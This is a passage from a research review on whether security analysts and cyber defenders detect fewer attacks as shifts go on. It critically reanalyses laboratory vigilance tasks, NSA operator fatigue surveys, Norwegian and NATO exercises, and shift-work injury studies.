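| "Yes" guesses during lapses (g) | 70% | 56% |
| Cutoff (κ) | 498.6 | 498.6 |
| Error in estimating the average (τ) | 8.7 | 8.0 |

For readings that average 510, the formula gives almost the same chance of a report at the start (89%) as at the end (90%). Across all trials, hits and false alarms each fell by about one percentage point, and the data were compatible with no change. False alarms stayed near 30%, so the floor effect can't explain the result.

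The cutoff may have stayed stable because the researchers told participants that malicious activity usually gave values above 500. Participants could hold that number in mind instead of working out a threshold from experience, whereas few analysts have such a clear rule. The researchers also excluded 20 people whose d' was below 0.25 in any of the three four-minute blocks. This removed people who had misunderstood the task, but it could also have removed anyone whose performance collapsed towards the end.

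The decline may be large again when signals are rarer. Gyles and her co-authors cite a 2019 experiment in which people did simple arithmetic on pairs of digits and no more than 2% of events were signals. The hit rate fell by roughly 35 points from the first six minutes to the next six. Even that signal rate is at least a hundred times the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured in a working SOC.

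### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, questions whether the decline is a property of human attention. He calls it a form of "iatrogenic disease", meaning one caused by the treatment. In his account, someone else decides what counts as a signal and requires the observer to keep watching for it. Hancock sees the observer's declining detection as a sensible adjustment to poor conditions, not a loss of capacity. He holds the people who design displays and jobs responsible for improvement, and argues that well-designed work would not require such monitoring.

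One reply to Hancock is that the decline also appears outside the laboratory. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (2018) lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and airport baggage screening among the settings where it occurs. This answers the objection that the effect is limited to the laboratory, but it doesn't refute most of Hancock's argument, because those jobs impose monitoring too. His argument fits the feedback results well, since performance declines less when observers have a reason to keep trying.

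Hancock's objection implies that in network defence the arrangement of the work matters as much as its length. An analyst who picks the next alert from a queue, follows it up and sees the outcome is less constrained, in Hancock's sense, than one who must stare at a dashboard. A trial that required its blue team to watch a screen continuously could cause a decline that the same people would not show in their ordinary jobs.

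### Three traces in triage records

Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and momentary lapses can all make an analyst miss the same number of attacks, but they would affect other alerts differently. Suppose an analyst starts a shift by escalating 1% of harmless alerts, 80% of subtle attacks and 99% of obvious ones. The table shows how each of the three could lower the figure for subtle attacks to 69%.

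| | Harmless alerts escalated | Subtle attacks escalated | Obvious attacks escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Lost sensitivity (judgements 70% noisier) | 8.5% | 69% | 91% |
| Stricter criterion | 0.4% | 69% | 98% |
| Lapses (14% of alerts get no attention) | 0.9% | 69% | 85% |

Analysts who lose sensitivity are worse at telling real attacks from harmless alerts, so they close more alerts about real attacks and escalate more harmless ones to senior colleagues. Their tickets may show all the usual checks but reach the wrong conclusion. If they also start requiring more evidence before they escalate, false escalations may not rise, so the lack of a rise doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity.

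With a stricter criterion, the analyst escalates fewer alerts of every kind, and a larger share of those escalated are worth a senior colleague's time. Nearly all the additional misses are borderline cases. Their tickets may record a suspicious detail, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, that earlier in the shift would have led the analyst to escalate.

Lapses depend little on an alert's difficulty, so the analyst misses obvious attacks almost as readily as subtle ones. The records might show unopened alerts, alerts closed within seconds without any lookups, or a gap in activity followed by normal work. The lapses in Gyles's model are broader, because participants still pressed the key in more than half of them, which in a SOC would look like careless escalation.

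Ordinary records contain too few real attacks to fill the two right-hand columns, but they contain plenty of harmless alerts. The analyst with noisier judgement would escalate about 17 of 200 harmless alerts, and the stricter analyst about one. Lapses barely change the escalation rate for harmless alerts, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.9% would take tens of thousands of alerts in each period. Timestamps and lookup logs are more useful for detecting lapses, although a fully attentive analyst with a long queue may also close alerts hurriedly or leave them unopened.

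## Experiments with simulated network defence

Researchers can test directly whether defenders detect less as a watch goes on by sitting people at a simulated security console and counting what they miss. Few have done so. In *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) found three such tasks, all belonging to the United States Air Force. The same team then built a fourth.

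McIntire and colleagues published the earliest of the Air Force tasks in 2013. Twenty military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute sessions. They memorised three suspicious combinations of network address and port (a number that identifies the service a connection uses), then looked for them in one part of the screen. In another part, they watched a graph of network traffic and pressed a button whenever it rose above a red line. As the sessions went on, they detected fewer signals and blinked more often and for longer. The researchers argued that eye tracking could show when an operator needs rest or replacement.

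Changes in blinking can't be used to explain why detection fell, because anything that changes steadily over 40 minutes, such as dryness of the eyes, will correlate with a steady decline. Comparing the two parts of the task would have been more informative. Under Parasuraman and Davies's classification, checking against memorised addresses is a successive task and checking against a visible red line is a simultaneous one, so the classification predicts that any loss of sensitivity would affect the addresses. Guidetti and colleagues apply the two labels the other way round. They note that McIntire's team had the data to compare the two parts but did not report the comparison.

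In 2015, Mancuso and colleagues had participants monitor a scrolling list of connections. Participants memorised four features of a fictitious hacker's traffic and reported any connection that matched at least three of them. The display also coloured each connection by how many features it matched, to resemble Air Force systems. Participants could therefore ignore the features and watch for purple and red, so it is unclear how much they had to use their memory.

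### A drop in the last ten minutes

The most detailed results on time on task come from a single experiment. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues first reported it in a short conference paper, *Cyber Vigilance* (2014), then gave the full figures in a journal article with the same main title (2016). The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

The researchers recruited 24 volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and the surrounding area and paid them $45 each. The display resembled the one in Greenlee's triage task. It listed the sources of six connections in one column and their destinations in another, each as a 12-digit address with a two-digit port. Each update added a new entry to the top of each column and pushed the older ones down. The signal was a new entry that exactly matched an older one in its column, and participants had three seconds to respond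 by pressing the space bar. They trained for 15 minutes, with a recorded voice telling them whether they were right, and then watched for 40 minutes without feedback.

Six people did each of four versions, which differed in event rate and signal probability. The paper reports the results as percentages, which can be converted to counts using the number of signals in each version.

| Updates per minute | Signal probability | Minutes 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 |
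|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 23 (96%) | 23 (96%) | 18 (75%) |
| 16 | 5% | 29 of 48 (60%) | 29 (60%) | 28 (58%) | 21 (44%) |
| 8 | 20% | 92 of 96 (96%) | 88 (92%) | 85 (89%) | 77 (80%) |
| 16 | 20% | 148 of 192 (77%) | 149 (78%) | 147 (77%) | 149 (78%) |
| Mean of the four percentages | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

On average, detection held steady for half an hour and then fell by 11 points, whereas the classic curve falls quickly at first and then levels off. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that their volunteers were unusually motivated, because they were being paid well for what the experimenters described as a critical Air Force assignment, and that extra effort kept their detection up until their mental resources ran low. Alternatively, practice may have hidden an early decline, since participants had only 15 minutes of training and could still have been improving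 during the first half-hour.

The late step looks less convincing in the individual rows. With frequent signals, detection fell in every period in the slow version, much as in older experiments, but didn't fall at all in the fast version. Only the two versions with rare signals show a step, and their detection rates are based on the fewest signals.

The slow version with rare signals had only four signals per person in each period, so its fall from 88% to 75% between the first period and the last means that six people together missed three more signals. They missed five more in the last period than in the third. Because the overall mean gives each version equal weight, those five signals account for about half of the 11-point drop. If every signal counts equally, participants caught 283 of 360 in the third period and 265 in the last, a fall from 79% to 74%. This calculation is also biased,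 because more than half of the signals came from the version with no decline.

The six misses came from two or three people, because only two patterns fit the published standard error of 15.8 points. Either one person missed all four signals and two others missed one each, or two people missed three each. In both cases, at least half of the group missed nothing in the last ten minutes. One person who briefly gave up could have produced most of the fall in that version.

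Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the whole result. The change over time was statistically significant across the 24 participants (p = 0.008), and detection was lowest at the end in three of the four versions. The tests found no significant difference in the shape of the decline by event rate or signal probability, but with six people in each version, the experiment could not establish whether the shape depends on either.

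The results also fit poorly with the depletion account that Sawyer and colleagues favour. On that account, faster updates should drain mental resources sooner, and participants rated the fast versions as more demanding (60 out of 100, against 48 for the slow ones). Yet the fast version with frequent signals, which has by far the most data, shows no decline in detection over time. Faster updates did lower detection from the start, and in pilot tests people could not do the task effectively at 24 updates a minute.

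Participants made false alarms less than 1% of the time, so the researchers did not analyse them. As in other experiments with this floor effect, it is impossible to tell whether participants became less sensitive or more cautious. Slower reactions could also explain the additional misses, because finding a match but pressing after the three seconds counted as both a miss and a false alarm. Together, the 24 participants saw about 2,500 harmless updates in each period, so a false-alarm rate just under 1% would allow for about 25 late presses, more than the 18 additional misses in the last period. These results are weak evidence for the researchers' proposal of 30-minute shifts.

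### Three screens in Western Australia

In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) tried to simulate a modern console more closely. Their Western Australian Cyber Defence Task (WACDT) gives the participant three jobs, each on its own monitor. The left monitor shows 16 icons representing decoy files, which defenders plant to catch data thieves, and the participant presses two keys when an icon starts to flicker between green and red. On the centre monitor, the participant rates the severity of queued alerts using a scale learned beforehand. The ratings feed bar charts on the right monitor, where the participant must report the network address behind any bar that crosses a threshold.

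The 25 participants came from a cyber security research organisation and a pool of trainee analysts in the state government. They averaged about six years of experience in the field, so they resemble working defenders more closely than Sawyer's volunteers did. Each did two one-hour sessions, and the researchers balanced the order. In the constant session, the task stayed at maximum difficulty. In the other, difficulty rose steadily from minimum to maximum. Signals on the left screen became twice as frequent, the flicker sped up until it was hard to see, and more bars hovered just below the threshold.

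Average performance improved in the constant session and declined in the session with rising difficulty. In each session, 24 of the 25 people showed the same trend as the average. The researchers scored performance as the percentage of correct responses among all hits, misses and false alarms. For each screen, they calculated Sen's slope, the median rate of change between all pairs of points in the series.

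| | Constant maximum difficulty | Rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Left screen (flickering icons) | +0.23 | −0.79 |
| Centre screen (alert ratings) | +0.51 | −1.77 |
| Right screen (bar charts) | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| Whole task | +0.44 | −0.95 |

The paper gives no unit for these slopes. Its statistical thresholds match a series of 30 data points, which suggests that the slopes are in percentage points per two-minute interval. If so, the overall score rose by about 13 percentage points over the constant session and fell by about 27 over the other session.

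Guidetti and colleagues take the decline under rising difficulty as evidence that the task produces a vigilance decrement. But difficulty and time on task increased together in that session, so even someone who stayed fresh would probably have scored lower at the end. The session with constant settings is the better test of time on task, and it showed no decrement.

Practice is the most likely reason for the improvement. The investigator demonstrated the task before each session, but participants still had to learn to divide their attention between three unfamiliar jobs. If practice is the explanation, people who did the constant session second should have improved less, because they had already spent an hour on the other version. The published averages combine both orders, so readers can't check this. Practice may also have hidden a time-on-task decline. To separate the two effects, researchers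 could train people until their scores stopped rising, then compare their performance in equally difficult ten-minute periods at the beginning and end of a session.

The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. The software recorded a miss only when the participant did something else while a signal was present, so it did not count the simplest kind of lapse, in which someone stared past the screens and did nothing. But a participant who worked quickly through the centre queue while an icon flickered could collect misses on the left. The decline may therefore partly reflect how people divided their time among the screens.

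Guidetti (2022), in *Measuring and mitigating cyber vigilance decrement in network defence personnel*, also used the task in a study that tracked blood flow in the brain with near-infrared light. The study identified several features that indicated when an analyst's vigilance was declining. According to Edith Cowan University, where Guidetti did the research, each version of the task had its own type of brain response, which corresponded to whether people got better or worse at detecting threats. But only one version became harder over time, so the difference in brain response could come from the difficulty of the work. A blood-flow monitor would be useful in a SOC only if it could distinguish declining vigilance from a heavier workload.

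### False alarms and rare attacks

Two other experiments varied the mix of harmless and malicious items. They provide little evidence about time on task, but they help show how people judge alerts when almost all are harmless.

For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed data from 51. Participants played junior analysts and judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Each alert listed details such as the number of failed logins and the likelihood that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on what to escalate. Participants worked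 at their own pace and did not learn whether their judgements were right.

For one group, half of the alerts were false alarms. For the other, 86% were, which is closer to real intrusion detection systems.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks among the 50 alerts | 25 | 7 |
| Median share of real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Mean share of real attacks escalated | 78% | 69% |
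| Median precision (share of escalations that were real attacks) | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The paper describes precision as "47% lower" in the group with more false alarms. The difference is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. Most of it would appear even if both groups judged alerts equally well, because the group with more false alarms had fewer real attacks to escalate. For example, an analyst might escalate 83% of real attacks and 21% of harmless alerts to a senior colleague. With 25 of each, the analyst escalates about 21 real attacks and five harmless alerts, so precision is 80%. With seven real attacks and 43 harmless alerts, the same analyst escalates about six real attacks and nine harmless alerts, and precision falls to 39%.

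The average scores suggest that people in the 86% group escalated a slightly smaller share of harmless alerts, about 23% compared with 28%. Their mean hit rate was also lower, as would be expected if they had become a little more cautious. The difference in hit rate, which the paper calls "sensitivity" (not the same as d'), was not significant (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence that false alarms don't harm detection, because each person in the 86% group saw only seven real attacks, so a single miss changed their hit rate by 14 points.

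The 86% false-alarm group took 40% longer over the same number of alerts, perhaps because they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. Similarly, Dutt and colleagues found in 2012 that people who trained on alerts that were 52% real later identified more real threats and raised fewer false alarms than people who trained on alerts that were 12% real. In a SOC, slower decisions lengthen the queue, so many false alarms could delay the response to an attack even if analysts eventually recognise it.

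In Layman and Roden's experiment, participants made faster decisions as the session went on, either because they had learned the task or because they were tired and hurrying. Each participant saw the alerts in random order, so comparing the accuracy of early and late decisions could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only the change in speed.

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the proportion of attacks. In a series of experiments by Sawyer (2015), one of them on cyberattacks, people were also more accurate when targets were more common. As software filters out more attacks, those that get through become rarer and people become more likely to miss them,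 which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox".

On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold drop in signal probability lowers the detection rate by the same number of percentage points. Going from 1% to the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured in a SOC would then lower it about one and a half times as much as going from 20% to 1%. The experiment can't support extrapolating that far, because it tested only three probabilities and gave each person only three attacks at 1%. It does suggest that results from tasks with 5% or 20% signals overestimate the share of attacks people detect when attacks are much rarer.

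### How close the tasks come to alert triage

These tasks capture some of what makes triage tiring. Participants read through many similar-looking entries, most of them harmless, and seldom learn whether they were right. The Western Australian version adds the strain of watching several screens. But apart from Layman and Roden's, the tasks involve little investigation. Guidetti and colleagues list eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense requires of network defence analysts, and argue that McIntire's task left out eight of them.

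Sawyer's team concede that software could easily have found the matching addresses in their task, but they defend it as a stand-in for a new kind of attack that people must spot by eye until someone writes a detection rule. That defence is reasonable for a short emergency, but analysts spend most of a shift on other work. Layman and Roden's participants did something closer to ordinary triage, weighing several facts before deciding whether to escalate. However, they averaged only 16 to 21 seconds per alert, whereas *SherAgent* gives 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity one.

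The Air Force task was also unusually fast. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. That is about three alerts a minute for a whole team, which handles about one of them. Each of Sawyer's volunteers had to check 8 or 16 updates a minute alone, and got no credit for noticing a match after three seconds, even if it was still on the screen. If Broadbent was right that detection holds steady for signals that stay in view, such tasks overstate the decline in queue work and are a better guide to watching a live dashboard.

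Other features probably make the simulations easier than real shifts. Signals made up at least 5% of events in Sawyer's experiment and 20% in Mancuso's, far more than in a SOC. No session lasted longer than an hour, while Guidetti and colleagues cite a survey in which active-duty cyber defenders worked 10.5 hours a day with very few breaks. They suspect that McIntire's serving participants may have found the 40-minute session a welcome rest. Since some of these biases exaggerate the decline and others hide it, there is no simple way to convert an 11-point drop in the laboratory into a figure for a real shift.

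An hour on an invented network is also too short for volunteers to gain the local knowledge that shapes an analyst's judgement. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes how analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert because harmless local activity explains them. This saves time, but it could lead them to dismiss a real attack that triggers the same rule. But in a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

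Samples are small partly because working analysts are hard to recruit. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned triage experiment with 15 practitioners and 25 graduate students standing in for analysts, which was postponed because of a lack of resources and the demands of ethical review. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), people who could see an AI agent's verdicts on suspicious emails spent 53% more time on each malicious email than people who could not, with no significant difference in the average time per email. If analysts use such tools to choose where to concentrate, a time-on-task decline measured without them may not carry over to their work.

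A study of analysts over a full shift would also need a suitable measure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* proposes the drop in classification accuracy between the start of the shift and a given hour. If accuracy means the share of all alerts that an analyst classifies correctly, it would hardly reflect missed attacks, which are the most important failure. When one alert in 10,000 belongs to a successful attack, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be 99.99% accurate. Researchers would have to report hits and false alarms separately and plant enough realistic attacks to measure the hits.

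## Reports and recordings from long cyber operations and exercises

Real cyber operations and exercises can last a full working day or several days, whereas none of the simulated tasks ran for more than an hour at a stretch. Studies of this longer work have mostly recorded how tired people feel, how demanding they find the work or how many points they score, and rarely which attacks they detect.

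### The NSA stress survey

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has surveyed its own operators about fatigue. *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (Dykstra and Paul, 2018) describes a short questionnaire that operators complete immediately before and after an operation. Over three to five weeks per site, 126 operators at four NSA sites filled in 361 surveys, or about three each. Their operations lasted 5.1 hours on average (standard deviation 2.0 hours).

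The survey covered "tactical" operators, who use technical tools to achieve a particular effect on a network. According to eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018), Paul compared their work to that of a red team, which plays the attacker in an exercise. Dykstra and Paul contrast it with SOC monitoring, which usually involves little time pressure outside emergencies. The survey is therefore good evidence about several hours of intense keyboard work but weak evidence about analysts watching alerts.

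The researchers measured fatigue with the Samn-Perelli scale, which the US Air Force developed for pilots about to fly. Operators mark a point on a 20-point line that runs from "fully alert, wide awake" to "exhausted, unable to function effectively". They also rate their frustration before and after the operation, because preliminary studies showed that many were already frustrated by other things when they started. The remaining questions come only at the end and follow the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, Paul and Dykstra's slides for a 2018 conference talk, gives the average ratings.

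| Rating out of 20 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 6.19 | 9.47 |
| Frustration | 6.57 | 9.02 |
| Effort | | 10.01 |
| Mental demand | | 9.49 |
| Time pressure | | 6.41 |
| Physical demand | | 4.33 |
| Own performance | | 14.2 |

The researchers describe these changes as a 16% rise in fatigue and a 12% rise in frustration, with both figures calculated as shares of the 20-point scale. Relative to their starting levels, operators' fatigue ratings rose by 53% and their frustration ratings by 37%, although eWeek reported that operators were 16% more fatigued after an operation. These percentages can't be converted into missed attacks.

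Chance can't explain the rise in fatigue, and the four sites gave very similar results. But operators varied widely, as the published test statistic implies that the change in fatigue had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, more than the average rise of 3.3. If the changes follow a bell curve, operators were no more tired at the end than at the start in nearly a quarter of operations.

Participants may also have known what the researchers expected. After the first study, Dykstra and Paul presented their early findings to operators, which helped persuade other sites to take part. This probably had little effect on the ratings, because the later sites did not report more fatigue than the first.

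Dykstra and Paul report an overall workload score of 44.55 out of 100, which needs correcting. The six workload ratings produce exactly that score if a high rating for one's own performance counts as a heavy workload, but the standard index counts that rating the other way, so that feeling successful lowers the score. Reversing it gives about 38, compared with 52 for Greenlee's laboratory participants on the triage task and 40 on the escalation task. Experienced operators thus became noticeably more tired during work they did not find especially demanding.

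### The five-hour mark

Paul and Dykstra conclude in their slides that fatigue and frustration "begin to compound after 5 hours". They base this on a comparison of operations shorter and longer than five hours, in which both were about 10% higher in the longer operations. A steady rise over time would produce the same result, so the comparison doesn't show that either rises faster after five hours.

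If fatigue grows at a constant rate from the start, a rise of 3.28 points over 5.1 hours is 0.64 points an hour. Five hours is close to the average length, so the comparison splits the operations into two roughly equal groups. If lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two hours, the longer operations last about 3.2 hours more on average than the shorter ones. At the constant rate, they would add about two points more fatigue, which is 10% of the scale. To show that fatigue grows faster after five hours, researchers would need ratings from several points within each operation, or at least a plot of fatigue against length.

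Operation length was also a fairly weak predictor. It correlated at 0.21 with the increase in fatigue and 0.36 with the increase in frustration, so it accounted for about 4% and 13% of the variation. Some of this association may come from difficulty. Operators rated longer operations as more demanding on every workload scale except their own performance, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.38. An operation may run long because something has gone wrong, and the difficulty of the problem may tire operators as much as the hours do.

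The time before an operation matters too. An operator who begins at two in the afternoon after a morning of other work will have been awake longer than one who begins at nine. The survey included questions about when operators arrived at the office and when they last had a day off. The answers could help separate the effects of time before and during an operation, but the comparison at five hours doesn't account for either.

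### How well operators thought they did

Operators rated their own performance highly, at 14.2 out of 20, and no lower after long operations than after short ones (the correlation with length was 0.03). Only frustration was significantly related to these ratings. More frustrated operators thought they had done worse (a correlation of −0.32), though doing badly could equally have caused the frustration.

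One inference in the slides is that operators "always pull through with performance". Lynch, a journalist at the news site Fifth Domain, reported instead that the NSA had found a drop in performance after five hours. The survey supports neither claim, because nobody measured performance independently. Dykstra and Paul suspect that working where "failure is not an option" influenced how operators rated themselves. Their form also includes a question about whether the operator completed the objective, which is harder to misjudge, but the 2018 paper gives no results for that question.

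Exercises offer some evidence on how far such ratings can be trusted, because organisers know what the attackers did. At a Norwegian military exercise in which cadets investigated a staged intrusion, cadets who thought their team had been more successful tended to be on teams that gave fewer correct answers about the attack (p = 0.033). This is weak evidence, because the relationship was not significant in a regression (p = 0.10) and the researchers tested many correlations. In a published sample of nine teams from a 2017 NATO exercise, five rated their resistance to one attack lower than the attackers did, and none rated it higher. Self-ratings can apparently be wrong in either direction, so steady ratings over a long operation don't show that performance was steady.

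### Three 14-hour days in Norway

Ask, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the Norwegian exercise in *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*. The 36 cadets worked in teams of six. After two days of preparation, they spent three days monitoring a network and investigating the intrusion, working from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. with three meal breaks. The organisers made the scenario more complex and uncertain each day.

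At about nine each evening, the cadets answered four questions about the attack: how far it had progressed, how severe it was, how critical the affected system was and how urgently they needed to act. The study is one of the few exercise studies to compare defenders' judgements with the truth on successive days. Asking the questions at the same hour also controlled for time of day.

However, the analysis can't show whether the cadets got better or worse. To compare cadets with each other, the researchers standardised the scores within each day before averaging them. This set every day's average to zero, which removed any change between days.

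Even the raw daily scores would be difficult to interpret. The cadets gave very few correct answers on the first day, probably because they spent most of it installing sensors, and they had no basis for judging severity until the second. Their scores could therefore have risen from the first day to the third even if they were becoming more tired. The correct answer was also the highest option for three of the four questions, so a tired cadet who had begun to treat everything as an emergency would have scored well.

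*Situational States Influence on Team Workload Demands in Cyber Defense Exercise* (2021) reports on 13 cadets in a Norwegian exercise who rated their mood every day. Those whose mood varied more reported lower demands from working as a team. The researchers interpret variable mood as a sign of adaptability, but it could also mean that some days were easier than others. The study did not measure how well the cadets detected attacks.

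*The Influence of Team Workload Demands During a Cyber Defense Exercise* reports that three kinds of demand, including managing the team's emotions, explained 85% of the variation in dissatisfaction with the team. The published statistics imply a sample of about 13 people. In a sample that small, three irrelevant measures would explain about 25% of the variation by chance, so the true relationship is probably weaker than 85% suggests.

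### An hour of recorded keystrokes

Recording what people type avoids the problems of self-report. Savin, Asseri and colleagues (2023, *Battle Ground*) logged every key that ten members of a US university's hacking team pressed for an hour, with their consent. Eight played a capture-the-flag game in two teams of four, each defending its own machines while attacking the other's. The remaining two worked through training modules.

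The researchers calculated "keystroke accuracy" by dividing the length of each finished command by the number of keystrokes the player used to type it. A player who needs 26 keystrokes for a 23-character command scores 0.88. They plotted each player's number of commands and accuracy in ten-minute windows. Eight of the ten players became more accurate after the first ten minutes, and eight became less accurate in the last ten minutes.

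Savin and colleagues suggest this might reflect a warm-up and a cool-down, but say they can't tell whether stress or fatigue caused the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of ten players would decline in the final window about 5% of the time. The researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, which makes it less convincing.

The measure has other weaknesses. Accuracy counts as zero while a player is inactive, so someone who stopped typing to read or talk could appear to be making mistakes. The software also couldn't reconstruct commands that players recalled with the up-arrow key, so reusing earlier commands, which saves effort and may become more common as a game goes on, could lower measured accuracy. Typing accuracy also did not predict success. The team with lower accuracy and fewer commands appears to have won by 3,950 points to 3,146, although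 one passage in the paper reverses the scores.

An hour-long game would be too short to represent a full shift, even with a better measure. But the same recording method could be useful over a longer exercise if researchers first established each person's normal error rate, which this study did not do.

### Scores and reports from Locked Shields

The NATO exercise in which defenders underrated themselves was Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia organises. It has grown from nearly 900 participants in 2017 to more than 4,000 from 41 nations, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). National blue teams defend similar networks against the same kinds of attack, so the exercise is a promising source of evidence about change over time.

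*Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017) draws on the 2017 scores of 19 blue teams with about 30 members each. Teams that did better overall tended to earn higher marks for their written reports as the exercise went on, while the marks of weaker teams tended to fall. Maennel suggests that the weaker teams had given up or failed to improve, but tiredness would fit the pattern just as well. The timeline of these marks is confidential, so readers can't see how large the changes were or when they happened.

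The comparison is also partly circular because a team's final ranking includes the marks it earned late in the exercise. Teams that improve will therefore tend to rank higher even if every team's changes are random. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, an average across all 19 teams could have stayed flat while several teams got much worse.

Maennel also proposed a more direct measure based on five timestamps from each incident. The attackers' logs record when they acted, and the defenders report when they first noticed a compromise, how long they spent discussing it and how long they held out. Repeating the measurement throughout an exercise would show whether teams were taking longer to notice attacks. The 2017 test covered only one type of attack, on an industrial control system, so it could not show a trend.

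Time to detection has to be reported together with the number of misses. Suppose a team detects three attacks after 10, 20 and 60 minutes, an average of 30. Later it faces three similar attacks, detects two after 12 and 24 minutes, and misses the third. Its average detection time has fallen to 18 minutes, even though it was slower on the first two attacks and missed one.

Organisers might count the attacks that defenders miss by comparing the defenders' reports with the attackers'. *Exploratory Sequential Data Analysis of a Cyber Defence Exercise* (Andersson, Granåsen and colleagues, 2011) gives the number of attacks that each side reported during Baltic Cyber Shield 2010, grouped by the type of service attacked. Grouping the same reports by hour could reveal a decline, provided that someone matched the defenders' individual reports with the attackers'. If attackers record 20 attacks and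 defenders report 15, five of the defenders' reports could be false alarms, which would make the detection rate 50% rather than 75%.

### Why a steady score can hide a decline

Tiredness is one of several things that change a team's score during an exercise. Learning can raise it considerably. Before Locked Shields 2017, 52% of survey respondents said their team lacked people skilled in industrial control systems. Afterwards, half of the teams that answered said the members working on those systems had learned "significantly". Attacks also usually become more difficult during an exercise, as they did by design in Norway.

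The table shows two imaginary teams whose detection rates change by the same amount over three days, but for different reasons. For simplicity, each team's total change is the sum of the separate effects, in percentage points.

| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on day one | 60% | 60% |
| Effect of learning the network | +20 | +5 |
| Effect of tiredness | −20 | 0 |
| Effect of harder attacks | −5 | −10 |
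| Detection on day three | 55% | 55% |

The two teams have identical scores, even though rest would help the first greatly and the second not at all. More scores from the same exercise would not distinguish them, because hours worked, knowledge of the network and attack difficulty all increase together. The session with rising difficulty in the Western Australian experiment had the same flaw, as do competitions in which AI attackers face the same defenders in a fixed order.

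The team may also change during an exercise. One Locked Shields team reported that after it lost its power systems, members of other subgroups tried to help the industrial control specialists. Such a move could improve detection on one part of the network and weaken it elsewhere, even if nobody is tired. If tired defenders are replaced with fresh ones who don't know the network, comparing the newcomers with the original team measures the benefit of rest combined with the disadvantage of unfamiliarity.

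Early failures can also affect later scores. Maennel found that teams whose attackers were slow to succeed at the start defended better throughout. Those teams may have been more skilled or better prepared. But an intruder who already controls several machines can use them for later attacks, so a team might keep losing points for a mistake it made before it was tired.

Locked Shields awards points for keeping services available, answering requests and resisting attacks, and deducts points for restoring a machine to its original state. A team's total could therefore fall because it restored several machines after correctly detecting intrusions on them.

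### One defender over several days

None of these studies measured how one defender's detection rate changed over a full multi-day exercise, and there may be no study that has. *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator* (Sommestad and Hunstad, 2013) comes closest. In its experiment, attackers targeted five computer networks over four days while a system administrator reviewed the alarms from an intrusion detection system. Compared with the system's unfiltered output, the administrator significantly increased the share of alarms that corresponded to real attacks, without significantly reducing the probability of detecting an attack.

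That result covers the whole experiment, so it doesn't show whether the administrator was as effective on the fourth day as on the first. But the comparison with software is useful for studying fatigue, because an intrusion detection system with fixed rules neither tires nor learns. If it flags 50 attacks on the first day and 30 on the last, researchers can calculate the share of flagged attacks that the administrator recognised each day, and so avoid blaming the administrator for attacks that never produced an alarm. This would only partly isolate the effect of fatigue, since the flagged attacks might still become subtler and the administrator would still be learning.

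Suitable recordings may already exist. Rivera's *Sabermetrics for Cyber* describes how Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute records in detail what participants do in cybersecurity competitions. To calculate a detection rate from such records, researchers would have to match them with the attackers' logs and establish which attacks each defender could have seen. They would also need many more attacks per person each day than the dozen signals per half-hour in Mackworth's clock test, which were too few to measure one person's decline.

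## Shift length, night work and handover in round-the-clock jobs

Factories and hospitals have run around the clock for much longer than SOCs, and researchers have used their injury records to compare the risk of a mistake at different hours and on different nights. An injury differs from a missed alert, so the percentages don't apply directly to SOCs. But they come from people doing their ordinary jobs for eight or twelve hours at a time, conditions that a 40-minute laboratory task can't reproduce.

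### Risk by hour of shift

Raw injury counts are misleading for comparing shifts because fewer people usually work at night. If 100 people on the day shift suffer ten injuries and 40 people on the night shift suffer five, the night shift has half as many injuries but a rate 25% higher. The work may differ too. Folkard and Lombardi (2004), in *Toward a “Risk Index” to Assess Work Schedules*, note that factories often keep longer and safer production runs for the night. They built on an earlier review by Folkard and Tucker and pooled only studies in which the underlying danger appeared equal across shifts or the researchers had corrected for differences.

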